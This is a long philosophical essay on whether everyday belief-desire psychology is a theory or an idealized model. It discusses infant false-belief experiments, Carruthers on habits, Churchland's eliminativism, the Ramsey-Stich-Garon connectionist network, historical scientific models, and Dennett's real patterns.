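None of the four principles is strictly true, since a man can, for example, look for a parcel he has never seen. But an observer who follows them will pass many tests that psychologists have treated as proof of an understanding of belief. In a well-known experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, an adult sees a piece of melon go into one box, and it moves to another while she is away. How long infants looked at what she did next suggested that they expected her to reach into the first box. They may have understood that she had a false belief, or they may have followed the fourth principle and expected her to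 act as if the melon were where she last saw it.

The minimal theory fails when a person is mistaken about who or what something is. Suppose Mitch believes Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is Samantha. It does not follow that he believes Samantha is in Baltimore, and he may keep looking for her elsewhere. But if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he registers Samantha there, just as anyone who stands to the left of Charly stands to the left of Samantha. Mitch's search would baffle an observer who knew that Charly was Samantha but had only the minimal theory.

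Butterfill and Apperly designed an experiment to test this prediction in infants. A puppet looks like one person from one side and like another from the other side. The infant sees it turn round, but an adult across the table sees only one face, and later only the other. The adult should conclude that there are two puppets. When the puppet leaves, she has reason to think one is still behind the screen, and she reaches for it. The reach should surprise an infant who has only the minimal theory, but not one who can attribute the mistake to the adult.

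Rose Scott and Baillargeon had already claimed that 18-month-olds can attribute such mistakes. They used two toy penguins, one solid and one that comes apart so that a key can go inside. The two look the same when the second is assembled. The infants seemed to expect an adult who saw the divisible penguin assembled to mistake it for the solid one and look for the divisible one under a cover. Butterfill and Apperly reply that the infants needed only to think about kinds of penguin. The infants could suppose that the adult reasons "this is a solid one, there is always one that comes apart, so one of those is under the cover", which involves no belief that one particular penguin is another.

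By 2015 Butterfill thought recent discoveries had shown how errors about identity could confirm which model infants and adults use. Apperly and colleagues now say that their two-systems account never fully explained how people attribute full-blown beliefs, and their new proposal does not depend on whether that account succeeds. The minimal theory is also a model only in a weaker sense than Godfrey-Smith's. He describes a user who builds an imaginary mind and compares it with a real one. Infants who track registrations need not know that they are simplifying, and Butterfill and Apperly doubt that anyone explicitly represents the theory's four principles.

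### What toddlers expect

Much of the evidence from infants has become doubtful. According to *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers passed several versions of the test in which an object moves while someone is away, but later failures to repeat these findings suggest that their grasp of false belief is "fragile at best". The paper also offers a partial explanation for the failures. Most of the experiments showed a stranger looking for an object, and even adults rarely have reason to care what a stranger believes about an object in a box.

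A large group of laboratories then tested whether people take account of what someone else knows, which is easier than tracking a false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek while an eye tracker or webcam recorded where they looked. In some trials the chaser knew where the other character was hiding, and in others he did not. Viewers who take account of the chaser's knowledge should look ahead of him to the correct exit mainly when he knows the hiding place.

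The adults did so, but the toddlers did not, although in earlier trials they had correctly anticipated a chaser who was simply pursuing his goal. Lucie Zimmer, who worked on the study, reports in her doctoral thesis that the toddlers tended to look towards the real hiding place in both conditions, especially when the chaser was ignorant. She suspects that the animations may be part of the reason. The chaser moved back and forth when he knew the hiding place, which may have made the scene harder to follow, and in the other condition a bear remained visible and may have distracted the children. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or failed to show it.

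Either way, the result is a problem for both the minimal theory and the claim that toddlers understand belief. An ignorant chaser does not register the other character in the right place, so a toddler who followed the third principle should not have expected him to find that character. The adults' success does not show which model they used, because registration and belief lead to the same expectation here.

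The study belongs to ManyBabies, a collaboration that repeats findings about infants in many laboratories at once. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of its work and report that some findings replicate well, others do not, and larger samples do not remove the limits of the methods. Zimmer writes that the next step in this project is to find out whether adults' eye movements distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Testing children on false belief in this way would make little sense until that is known.

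### Slors and the reconstructed mind

Marc Slors's warning about the model-model fallacy applies to these experiments as well as to Maibom's waiter. Critics of the theory theory have long said that they seldom notice themselves attributing beliefs, and theory theorists have answered that the attribution is unconscious. Slors reverses this strategy by trying to explain why it *seems* to people that they attribute beliefs and desires all the time, when in his view they mostly do not.

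If someone asks the umpire why he retreated from a furious manager, he will say that the manager wanted to shout at him. On Slors's account, the umpire may simply have reacted to a large man striding towards him. Afterwards he uses talk of wants and beliefs to build a model of how he understood the manager, so that he can explain and justify his reaction. The explanation can be good, but the fallacy is to suppose that the reasoning in the model also took place in his head before he moved.

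Baker and colleagues' first experiment is open to this objection because they asked participants to rate beliefs and desires, which invited them to construct a model of that kind. The objection applies less clearly to the second experiment, in which participants had to find the carts. But participants had a still picture and unlimited time, and few people study a stranger's path so carefully in ordinary life.

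Adults in the hide-and-seek study looked towards the exit before the chaser got there, without being asked to explain anything. In other experiments that Butterfill and Apperly describe, adults were slower and less accurate at counting the objects they could see when an irrelevant person in the picture saw a different number. These results count against the idea that people take account of what others see and know only when they have to give reasons. But they don't show people tracking anything richer than registration. The best evidence for quick, unprompted understanding fits something simpler than the full belief-desire model, which gets its best support from tasks in which people deliberate. Slors could accept all of this and still hold that people mostly use the full model to reconstruct and justify.

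### Habits, tennis and a bear

The philosopher Peter Carruthers criticizes the belief-desire model on different grounds. He thinks people use it constantly, and that it is often wrong about what they do. In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he argues that whole classes of action fall outside the model, including habits and fast skilled movements. He gives examples of these, and of actions driven by emotion, in a short essay, *Illusions of Intentionality*.

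A man who has made coffee every morning for years comes into the kitchen, takes down the grinder and fetches the beans. Asked why, he says he wanted coffee and knew he had to grind the beans first. According to Carruthers, that explanation is false. The man had that goal when he formed the habit, but now the sight of the kitchen triggers the whole sequence. People notice this only when a habit misfires, as when someone goes to the bathroom in the afternoon for nail scissors, switches on the light and finds himself brushing his teeth.

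A fast first serve in tennis reaches the receiver in about half a second, and he takes almost that long to become conscious of anything he sees, so he has almost no time to choose his stroke consciously. A separate, faster visual pathway guides his arm. Yet he will say that he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to play it cross-court. Similarly, a hiker who runs from a bear may explain that she wanted to get to safety, although a sense of danger set her legs moving before she could form a plan.

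These cases are evidence about the people being interpreted, and they do not show that observers lack a belief-desire model. Carruthers holds that everyone has a faculty that automatically interprets behaviour, including their own, in terms of beliefs and desires. If he is right, people apply the model far outside the range where it fits, usually without noticing. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people use the model carefully and know it is a simplification.

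How badly the model fits depends on what its user claims. Someone who claims only that the man in the kitchen will behave like a person who wants coffee predicts correctly, but if Carruthers is right about habits, someone who claims that a present desire for coffee caused him to reach for the grinder is wrong. In the nail scissors case, even the prediction fails. A friend who knew only what the man wanted and believed would have expected him to open the cabinet, and would have needed to know about the evening habit to expect the toothbrush.

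Carruthers accepts the model for some purposes. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says the model gets much right about decisions people make in the light of their beliefs and desires, though it neglects how large a part pleasure and displeasure play. He is less satisfied with its treatment of belief. A juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty seems to have formed a belief, but in *Belief and Knowledge* Carruthers thinks that in many such cases she has formed an intention to think and act from then on as if he were guilty. He also rejects degrees of belief. On his view, a person who judges something likely has an ordinary belief whose content includes a rough magnitude of likelihood, of a kind that many animals also represent. The 0.9 that an observer writes in the table for the woman's belief would then be part of what she believes rather than a measure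 of how strongly she believes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Carruthers's critique. He relies on a small group of English-speaking philosophers to say what the everyday theory is, but he also holds that the theory is innate and common to the whole species. If so, it is odd that only philosophers in one tradition have stated it accurately. He may have refuted their tidy version of the model while ordinary people use a looser one that has always allowed for habit. For example, people say "I did it without thinking" and expect others to understand.

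### Models or stored generalizations

The food truck results are evidence against the possibility that observers use no model and rely only on narrow generalizations, such as "people want what they walk towards". The student walked to the Korean truck, yet people said he preferred Mexican food. The rival account built from motion cues also needed new weights for each task. Someone who can work out what an agent would do in an unfamiliar layout has more than a list of past associations.

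Broad generalizations are much harder to rule out. A person could store the assumption that people are roughly rational as a law about human beings and derive the same judgements from it. Baker and colleagues speak of an "intuitive theory", and by "model-based" they mean only that the observer represents how mental states cause actions. Churchland could say that his laws represent this too. Glennan faces the same problem. He holds that children build models more than theories, but a child who predicts well might be doing either.

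When a prediction fails, people who use a model should respond differently from people who believe a law. Suppose observers repeatedly see a hungry student walk past his favourite food truck while it is open. If they believe a law that people take efficient means to their ends, this is a counterexample, and they should trust the law a little less when the next student appears. Observers who use a model should conclude that it fits this student badly and still use it for the next one, much as a biologist keeps the one-locus model when it does not match one set of fitnesses. The contrast is imperfect, because someone whose law includes the clause "other things being equal" can also keep it by saying that other things were not equal.

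A better test would vary what people need the judgement for. An experimenter could ask for a quick guess about where the student is heading, then for a judgement about him that his job depends on, and each time ask whether people really are as rational as the guess assumed. People who use an idealized model should rely on the assumption for the guess, drop it when the job is at stake, and say both times that it is not strictly true. If they defend it as true whenever they rely on it, they are treating it as a theory. The five scenarios that Baker and colleagues left out would be useful, since nobody can explain what the student does in them without giving up part of the assumption that he is rational.

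## Whether a model can be refuted and discarded

Suppose experiments showed that people do treat the belief-desire model as a model. Churchland's case against belief would then seem to have no target. Godfrey-Smith expects the dispute over eliminativism to dissolve at this point, and the reasoning behind that expectation runs as follows:

1. On Churchland's pattern of argument, beliefs do not exist because the theory that posits them is false.
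2. Only something that makes claims about the world can be false.
3. A model makes no claims about the world.
4. Folk psychology is a model.
5. So folk psychology is not false, and nobody can eliminate belief on this pattern.

Premise 1 describes Churchland's argument correctly, but an eliminativist doesn't need to claim that folk psychology is a theory. It is enough that people share a concept of belief and that nothing in the world comes close to fitting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cherubs presumably belong to no quasi-scientific theory, and that this is no reason to think they exist. Someone who builds an imaginary mind out of beliefs and desires also has a concept of belief, so the conclusion protects belief from Churchland's argument but not from other eliminativist arguments.

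Premise 3 follows from the way Giere and Godfrey-Smith use the word "model", but a structure that makes no claims cannot be true either. Bogdan (2015) sees everyday psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another. He points out that if it is not a theory of the mind, this undermines both eliminativism and intentional realism, the view that beliefs and desires are real. Realists often argue that people predict one another so well that folk psychology must be roughly true. Anyone who accepts premise 3 has to give up this argument along with Churchland's, but can still make the weaker claim that people resemble the model in whatever respects made the predictions succeed.

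Premise 4 is the least secure, because the experiments do not settle it and Godfrey-Smith offers his account for only one aspect of folk psychology. An eliminativist could also target folk psychology in Stich and Ravenscroft's external sense, the theory philosophers assemble from everyday remarks. But even an eliminativist who accepts all four premises has a good reply.

### The claims that people make with the model

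An eliminativist can reply that people still make claims when they use the model. A friend who says that a woman walked to the café because she believed it was open is using the model to make a claim about her, and he may be wrong. Each construal of the model is a hypothesis about how real people resemble it, so the eliminativist can attack the construals one at a time, starting with the strongest.

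Ramsey, Stich and Garon made such an attack in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), although they took their target to be folk psychology itself. They think common sense includes a thesis they call propositional modularity, which is the view that beliefs have contents, help to cause other beliefs and actions, and are functionally discrete. Functionally discrete means that a person can gain or lose a single belief, and that one belief can be active while another is not.

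Ramsey and colleagues give two examples that make the thesis look natural. In the first, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In the second, Inspector Clouseau remembers the butler saying that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have been enough for that conclusion. On Ramsey and colleagues' account of common sense, we assume that Clouseau used one belief or both, and that there is normally a fact about which.

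Most earlier computer models of memory fit this thesis, unlike the one Ramsey and colleagues built. In a semantic network, for instance, each remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one proposition without changing the rest, and can check which nodes were active when the program answered a question.

### Sixteen sentences in one network

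Their Network A is a connectionist model, a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The activity of each hidden unit depends on the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, plus a number called the unit's bias. The output unit depends on the four hidden units in the same way.

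A sentence enters the network as a string of ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111, so "Dogs have fur" is

11000011 00001111

The researchers trained the network on ten true sentences of this kind and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified some new sentences correctly, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

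It is hard to say where this network stores the information that dogs have fur. The eleventh input unit, for example, is on for paws, fleas, legs and scales, so its four connections help determine the answers to nine of the sixteen sentences. All four hidden units contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that sentence to a semantic network would have meant adding one node. But Network B's weights and biases differed from Network A's in many places, and nobody could single out particular differences as representing the new sentence.

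Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer while the information about cats did not, because the network uses the same weights for both. They also conclude that the two networks share no feature of their weights and units that would explain why both count as storing that dogs have fur. Indefinitely many other networks would store it too, each in its own way. But in common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur are alike in a way that psychological laws can apply to. If human memory works like these networks, they argue, nothing in it is enough like a belief to count as one, and beliefs, like phlogiston, will turn out not to exist.

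Ramsey and colleagues make only a conditional claim, and do not argue that human memory does work this way. They also require that the network be a theory of memory itself, and not just of how the brain carries out some more familiar process. Critics objected that such a network might never cope with hundreds of thousands of sentences, and that Henry can learn where his keys are from a single remark, without the massive retraining the network would need. If the critics are right, people's memories do not work like Network A. The conditional could still be correct, but it would give no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

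### Looking for beliefs in the network

Other critics accepted the network and looked for something in it that could be a belief. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Other sentences produce other values, so the belief might be this pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the pattern lasts only while the sentence is at the input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all such dispositions depend on the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues do not see how one disposition could be active while another is inactive, as Clouseau's beliefs can be.

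The sentences in a word processor may be scattered over a computer's memory, and someone inspecting the memory might never guess that each one can be erased separately. Ramsey and colleagues concede that networks might contain a hidden code of this sort, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Egan reports that Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel described a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Researchers have since tried implanting single facts in language models, which are vastly larger networks, so whether networks contain such a code is now partly an experimental question.

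Egan's own objection is more general. She finds no argument for Ramsey and colleagues' step from the premise that no separate part of the network represents a proposition to the conclusion that the proposition's representation causes nothing. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell disease. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, whether or not the structure that makes it up has any special place in biochemistry. The example doesn't suit her point well, because biochemists know exactly which small change in the DNA is responsible. Ripples on a pond are a better example. Two ripples can cross the same patch of water, so that every drop takes part in both, and yet only the larger one may be able to tip a toy boat. Two things can therefore have separate effects even when they share their material. But ripples keep their shape as they cross, and finding out whether sentences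 in a network do anything similar takes further work.

Egan also thinks common sense includes no view about how beliefs are built. Children attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, but she knows of no evidence that they have any view on whether the causes of behaviour must have separate parts. On her minimal reading, a belief is an inner state that has content and helps to cause behaviour. To show how even this could be false, she imagines a robot that acts just like a person because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and speech organs by remote control. If most people were like the robot, their beliefs would not explain what they did. She thinks nothing short of such a strange discovery would clearly refute folk psychology.

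Someone who holds the model view can accept the conditional as true of one strong construal. If memory works like Network A, no separate state inside the woman sent her to the café, and there may be no fact about which of his two beliefs Clouseau used. But Network A does not contradict a person who meant only that Clouseau would have seen through the butler even without knowing about the train. That person and someone who makes the stronger claim can use the same model of Clouseau, in which the two beliefs are separate.

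Eliminativism therefore remains an option, but the eliminativist has to refute folk psychology one construal at a time. An eliminativist who refuted every construal except the purely predictive one would have most of what Churchland wanted. People could still predict one another by attributing beliefs, but they could no longer use those attributions to describe correctly what goes on inside a person.

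### Alchemy as a model

Another objection is that if calling folk psychology a model saves it from refutation, the same move should save any failed theory. Churchland made this objection in 1981 against functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it consists of. Functionalists argued that neuroscience could not displace belief, because talk of beliefs describes people at a more abstract level. Churchland replied with a story about alchemy to show that the same argument could defend a failed theory.

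In one tradition, alchemists explained the properties of substances by four spirits called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. They thought the spirit of mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. Churchland imagines that these ideas were still common sense when Lavoisier and Dalton were founding modern chemistry. A clever alchemist might then have said that "being ensouled by mercury" was a functional state, defined by reflecting light, turning liquid when heated, and uniting with other matter in the same state. Since many different materials could be in this state, the alchemist could dismiss discoveries about atoms as irrelevant. The alchemist could even claim to have made gold, in a weakened sense that included anything enough like gold in its behaviour. Churchland calls this strategy "a smokescreen for the preservation of error and confusion", and thinks a similar defence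 would rescue phlogiston and the four humours of medieval medicine.

An alchemist who had read Godfrey-Smith could have defended the four spirits even more easily, by saying that they were parts of a model, that a model is not a set of claims, and that Dalton had therefore refuted nothing.

The best reply is to grant the alchemist that his model is not false, because this gains him very little. Earlier alchemists claimed that metals really did contain spirits, and that claim stays false whatever he does with the model. He also has no reason to keep using the model, because it is useless. Chemists who know the elements can predict everything he can and a great deal more. If he says that a piece of tin resembles something with the spirit of mercury, the resemblance consists of shining and melting, which anyone can observe without the model.

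This reply is also a problem for defenders of belief. If alchemy can count as a model, then showing that folk psychology is one gives no reason to keep it. Churchland says the functionalists' defence would have worked equally well "no matter what haywire network of internal states" people had believed in, and the same is true here. Supporters of this defence have to add that the belief-desire model does something for its users that no rival does.

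They can at least point to a difference between the two histories. The alchemist in the story starts to take the spirits less literally only because modern chemistry has discredited his view. If Godfrey-Smith is right about drivers on the freeway and people with dogs, ordinary speakers varied how literally they took beliefs to suit their purposes, without any pressure from neuroscience.

### How scientists give up models

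Scientists give up models for several reasons. A rival model may serve every purpose better, or scientists may find no useful claim to make with the model. The range of things it fits may become too small to matter, or it may mislead the people who rely on it. These reasons often overlap, and an abandoned model may still have some use.

The second-century Greek astronomer Ptolemy predicted where the planets would appear by having each one travel around a small circle whose centre moved along a larger circle around the earth. His model of the moon brought it at times to little more than half its greatest distance, so it should sometimes have looked almost twice as wide as at others. Anyone could see that it didn't, but astronomers still used the model to predict the moon's direction. According to Toon, in *Fiction and scientific knowledge*, Pierre Duhem argued that astronomers commonly understood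 the whole system as a sort of fiction, and that Ptolemy did too, but others have questioned this.

In 1610 Galileo saw Venus almost fully lit. Ptolemy had placed Venus nearer to the earth than the sun, where it would never show more than a crescent. The observation refuted the claim that the planets are arranged as in his model, but it did not make the model any worse at predicting where in the sky to look for Venus. To replace it for that purpose, astronomers needed a more accurate model. Copernicus had put the sun at the centre in 1543, but tables based on his work were hardly more accurate than the old ones, and both could misplace Mars by several degrees. Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627 reduced such errors to a small fraction of a degree, and after that astronomers had little reason to calculate in Ptolemy's way.

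Toon describes what happened in terms he takes from the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger. A hypothesis is a claim whose truth people want to establish, and a fiction is a statement they know to be false but find useful. The Ptolemaic system was a hypothesis for at least some astronomers, but anyone who uses it today to find a planet uses it as a fiction. Astronomers gave up the system's circles and the earth's place at the centre but kept its planets. As Ramsey and colleagues remark, it would be something of a joke to say that Copernicus and Galileo had shown that Ptolemy's planets do not exist.

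The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom in 1913 that has kept a narrow range of use. An electron circles the nucleus in one of a series of permitted orbits, and the atom gives off light when the electron drops from a higher orbit to a lower one. In hydrogen, the energy of the nth orbit, in electronvolts, is

E = −13.6 / n²

When the electron drops from the third orbit to the second, the atom loses 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts. Light of that energy has a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, matching the bright red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists tried for years to treat helium, which has two electrons, in a similar way, but no arrangement of orbits gave the right energies. The quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926 gives the same energies for hydrogen, works for helium too, and contains no orbits. Physicists kept Bohr's energy levels and the jumps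 between them. Teachers still introduce the atom with his model, though some worry that students will go on picturing electrons as tiny planets.

Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The theory gives the right answer in many cases. If someone mixes a litre of water at 80 °C with a litre at 20 °C, the heat spreads evenly and the mixture ends up at about 50 °C. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used caloric to explain steam engines. He thought it drove an engine by falling from a high temperature to a low one, as water drives a mill, and that all of it reached the low temperature.

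Carnot's model misled its users because it did not allow for an engine turning some of the heat into work, as engines do. As late as 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought it probably impossible to turn heat into work. James Joule's experiments, which showed that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat, helped to change Thomson's mind within three years. Physicists then gave up the idea that heat is a fluid but kept Carnot's result that the greatest possible efficiency of an engine depends only on the two temperatures.

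Of the three cases, caloric is the most awkward for someone who defends belief by pointing to the model's usefulness. Engineers still get good answers by calculating how heat passes through a wall much as if it were a fluid that can't be created or destroyed, but no one infers that caloric exists. A model can remain in daily use even if the thing at its centre isn't real, so the usefulness of the belief-desire model would not by itself show that beliefs exist.

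### What cognitive scientists keep

Carnot's result and Ptolemy's planets survived because scientists took what they could use from an older model and left the rest. Godfrey-Smith thinks cognitive scientists treat folk psychology the same way. They start from the everyday model, "mine" it for structural ideas, and put some of its parts into new models, often after changing them.

Godfrey-Smith's main example is Kim Sterelny's work on the evolution of desire. Many animals seem able to get by with drives that represent nothing. A thirsty animal could become restless and drink when it comes across water, without any inner state that represents water as a goal. Sterelny asks why the ability to represent goals evolved. Godfrey-Smith observes that Sterelny keeps only one feature of the everyday concept of desire, the contrast between states that register how things are and states that concern what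 the animal wants, and ignores the rest.

A similar thing could happen to belief. A new model might replace propositions with more holistic contents, allow some information to reach only certain processes, and drop logic and probability as an account of how people reason, while still distinguishing information from goals. Godfrey-Smith thinks the question of whether such a model vindicates or undermines folk psychology is badly posed, because the new model resembles the old one in some respects and not in others. Whether scientists go on using the word "belief" will depend largely on practical matters, such as whether they want to stress what has changed or what has stayed the same.

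Churchland could object that chemists dropped "phlogiston" because they thought there was no such thing, not merely to stress what was new. But it is hard to state a general rule for such cases. Ramsey and colleagues, who need such a rule more than Godfrey-Smith does, looked for one in the philosophy of science and found nothing close. They settle for asking whether the new entities seem "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old ones, and admit that the answer will be a judgement call.

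Anyone who talks of an everyday model and its scientific successors also assumes that people can tell the two apart. Some researchers think they can do so by vocabulary alone. The psychologist Derek Penn complains that folk psychology has "plagued" the study of animal minds, because his colleagues write about what chimpanzees know or understand. Hochstein, in *When does ‘Folk Psychology’ Count as Folk Psychological?*, argues that the use of such words doesn't make a theory folk psychology. Physics also took "time" and "space" from ordinary language, and nobody calls modern physics folk physics. Even if the theories that contain the words are false, that doesn't make them folk theories, since Newtonian mechanics did not become one when physicists found out it was false. Scientists might be able to do without the words, but they could also have done without many of the equations they use.

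Hochstein calls a use of "belief" scientific if theory and experiment inform it, and folk psychological otherwise. His example is the theory of planned behaviour, which social psychologists use to predict what people will do. They ask about beliefs and intentions, but also about social norms, circumstances, and how much control people think they have. He warns that dismissing such work as folksy would throw away data that neuroscientists need. Most of what psychologists know about the gambler's fallacy comes from studies of what people believe and expect after a run of losses. Even the careless remark that a frog "believes" any small, dark, darting object is food contains information about frogs that helped researchers study the cells in their visual system.

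Hochstein's criterion leaves many cases between ordinary and scientific language. A greengrocer who explains her own behaviour by unconscious wishes has picked up a theory from psychoanalysis. It is unclear whether that makes her use of "wish" scientific, or whether a better understanding of Freud would. Hochstein would probably not mind, since he thinks scientific language grows out of ordinary language without a sharp break. But without a sharp break, an eliminativist cannot easily discard the everyday notion of belief and leave psychology as it is.

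### Reasons to give up the belief-desire model

At present no rival does everything that the belief-desire model does. Churchland expects a completed neuroscience to replace it, but the history of biology suggests that neuroscience may serve a different purpose. In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith takes up the philosopher John Dupré's observation that molecular biologists have explained in great detail how cells make proteins and how muscles contract, but seldom use this knowledge to calculate what a whole organism will do next. The number of interacting parts would overwhelm them, so they tend to use a higher-level description for that. If neuroscience develops in the same way, it will explain how people make decisions, but colleagues who want to know whether an angry coworker will come to the four o'clock meeting will still ask what she thinks the meeting is about. They also need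 to make such a prediction quickly and with little effort.

The range of the model has shrunk a great deal, because people no longer apply it literally to the wind and the sea. Churchland describes this as a retreat, but it can also be seen as users finding out which targets the model fits. Bohr's atom went through something similar in about ten years. The retreat may not be over. If Peter Carruthers is right about habits and fast skilled movements, strong construals do not fit much of what people do every day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even some writers sympathetic to eliminativism, such as John Bickle, expect science to revise folk psychology and drop only some of its posits, a position called "revisionary materialism".

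The model may mislead people as well. Hochstein says that in everyday life most people predict what someone will do directly from her attitudes and ignore her culture and surroundings. He connects this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by what a person is like when the situation explains it better. He overstates this, since a customer who expects her waiter to bring the soup is relying on the situation and hardly thinks about the waiter's attitudes. But where people make this error, the remedy is to use the belief-desire model less, or to add circumstances to it, as social psychologists have done.

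Churchland's remaining complaint is that folk psychology has hardly changed since Sophocles. Its defenders reply that it has inspired successful research in scientific psychology. Hochstein's criterion weakens this reply. If experiments turn a psychologist's use of "belief" into a scientific one, the result counts as progress in science, and the everyday model may have hardly changed, as Churchland says.

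A lack of progress is not always a fault, however. In the same paper Churchland considers the law that a person who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will come to believe that *q*, "barring confusion, distraction, etc." He calls it "entirely on a par with the classical gas law", which he states with a clause that excludes very high pressure or density. His aim is to show that the folk law is not essentially normative. But chemists have known for well over a century that the gas law is not strictly true, and they still use it unchanged, with other models for high pressures. If the comparison is fair, it supports leaving the everyday model alone where it works. The complaint has more force against anyone who offers folk psychology as an account of learning or mental illness, because it has never explained these well despite having more than two thousand years to improve.

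The model could still be discarded gradually. Evidence can refute particular claims people make with it, and they can stop using it for one kind of target or purpose while keeping it for others. Some would like to start with criminal law. Michael Commons and Patrice Miller argued in 2011 that the law should replace folk psychology with behavioural science. The legal scholar Stephen Morse holds that the law must treat people as creatures who act on intentions, desires and beliefs. Courts now tell murder from accidental killing largely by asking what the defendant intended, so a court that gave up the belief-desire model would need another way to do it. Even if Commons and Miller found one, it would probably not help a friend who wants to know why a woman walked to a café.

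## Whether beliefs exist if belief is part of a model

As the case of caloric shows, people could use the belief-desire model forever without settling whether anyone has beliefs. Physics suggests three things that belief might be like:

- A gas molecule is a real thing, even when a chemist simplifies it to a point. She gets its size wrong, but there is something there for her to be wrong about.
- A centre of gravity summarizes something spread out. If a light rod one metre long has a 3-kilogram weight at one end and a 1-kilogram weight at the other, it balances 25 centimetres from the heavier weight. There may be nothing special about the rod at that point, which only sums up where the mass is.
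- A frictionless plane has no counterpart, because every real surface resists a sliding object at least a little.

Some icy slopes come close to being frictionless, however. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet gases exist. So people could have beliefs even if nobody has them exactly as the model describes. We could conclude that nobody has beliefs only if nothing about people, whether a state of the brain or a pattern in what they do, came close enough to the model's description to count as a belief.

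### Inner causes with few details

On Egan's minimal reading, belief is most like the molecule, a real inner cause that the friend can mention without saying how it is built. Egan argues that people mean to name causes when they attribute beliefs. The "because" in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" seems to work just as it does in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded." Courts also look beyond behaviour. They would not convict a man of murder if he killed someone under a hypnotist's control, since his own beliefs and desires did not produce the act.

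The word "because" is weaker evidence than Egan suggests. People also say a glass broke because it was fragile, but fragility is not a separate part of the glass. Curry, who prefers to see a belief as a pattern in what someone does, thinks and feels, could say that "because she believed" works the same way.

Egan has since given the content of a belief a different status from the belief itself. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she describes content as a way of modelling mental states for various purposes. She adds in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that people model the causes of behaviour using the logical relations among the sentences with which they attribute attitudes. From "The café is open" and "If it is open, I can get coffee there", it follows that the woman can get coffee. The friend uses this relation to track how one of the woman's states leads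 to another. The states can be real even if there are no sentences in her head, just as air can be warm without containing the numbers we use to measure its temperature.

### Patterns in a field of dots

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Some critics objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others that they are obviously real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that such points are abstract objects, and that only some of them are worth taking seriously. He defines "Dennett's lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. Centres of gravity help people describe real forces, which is a reason to call them real.

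To say when a pattern is real, Dennett uses a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black bars. Anyone can transmit the picture by stating the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits. It is much shorter to describe the bars. If a computer has reversed some dots at random, the sender can describe the bars and list the exceptions. When a share q of the dots is reversed, the shortest such list takes on average about

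900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits

| Share of dots reversed | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars adds a little to each figure. At 25 per cent, a description that mentions the bars is still shorter than a list of all the dots, but at 50 per cent it is longer. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

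His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Under this rule a certain group of five cells, called a glider, travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves. In principle someone could build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes, using about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, but the calculation would be enormous. If she realized that it was playing chess, she could often work out the move in her head, at some risk of error. She would be foolish to ignore the chess player's plans, even though they are not extra items on the grid, where everything is in plain view.

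Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this way. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but trying to predict it by tracing the light to his eye and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless. If Dennett is right, the woman's belief that the café is open is spread over what she does and would do, and no item in her brain has to correspond to it.

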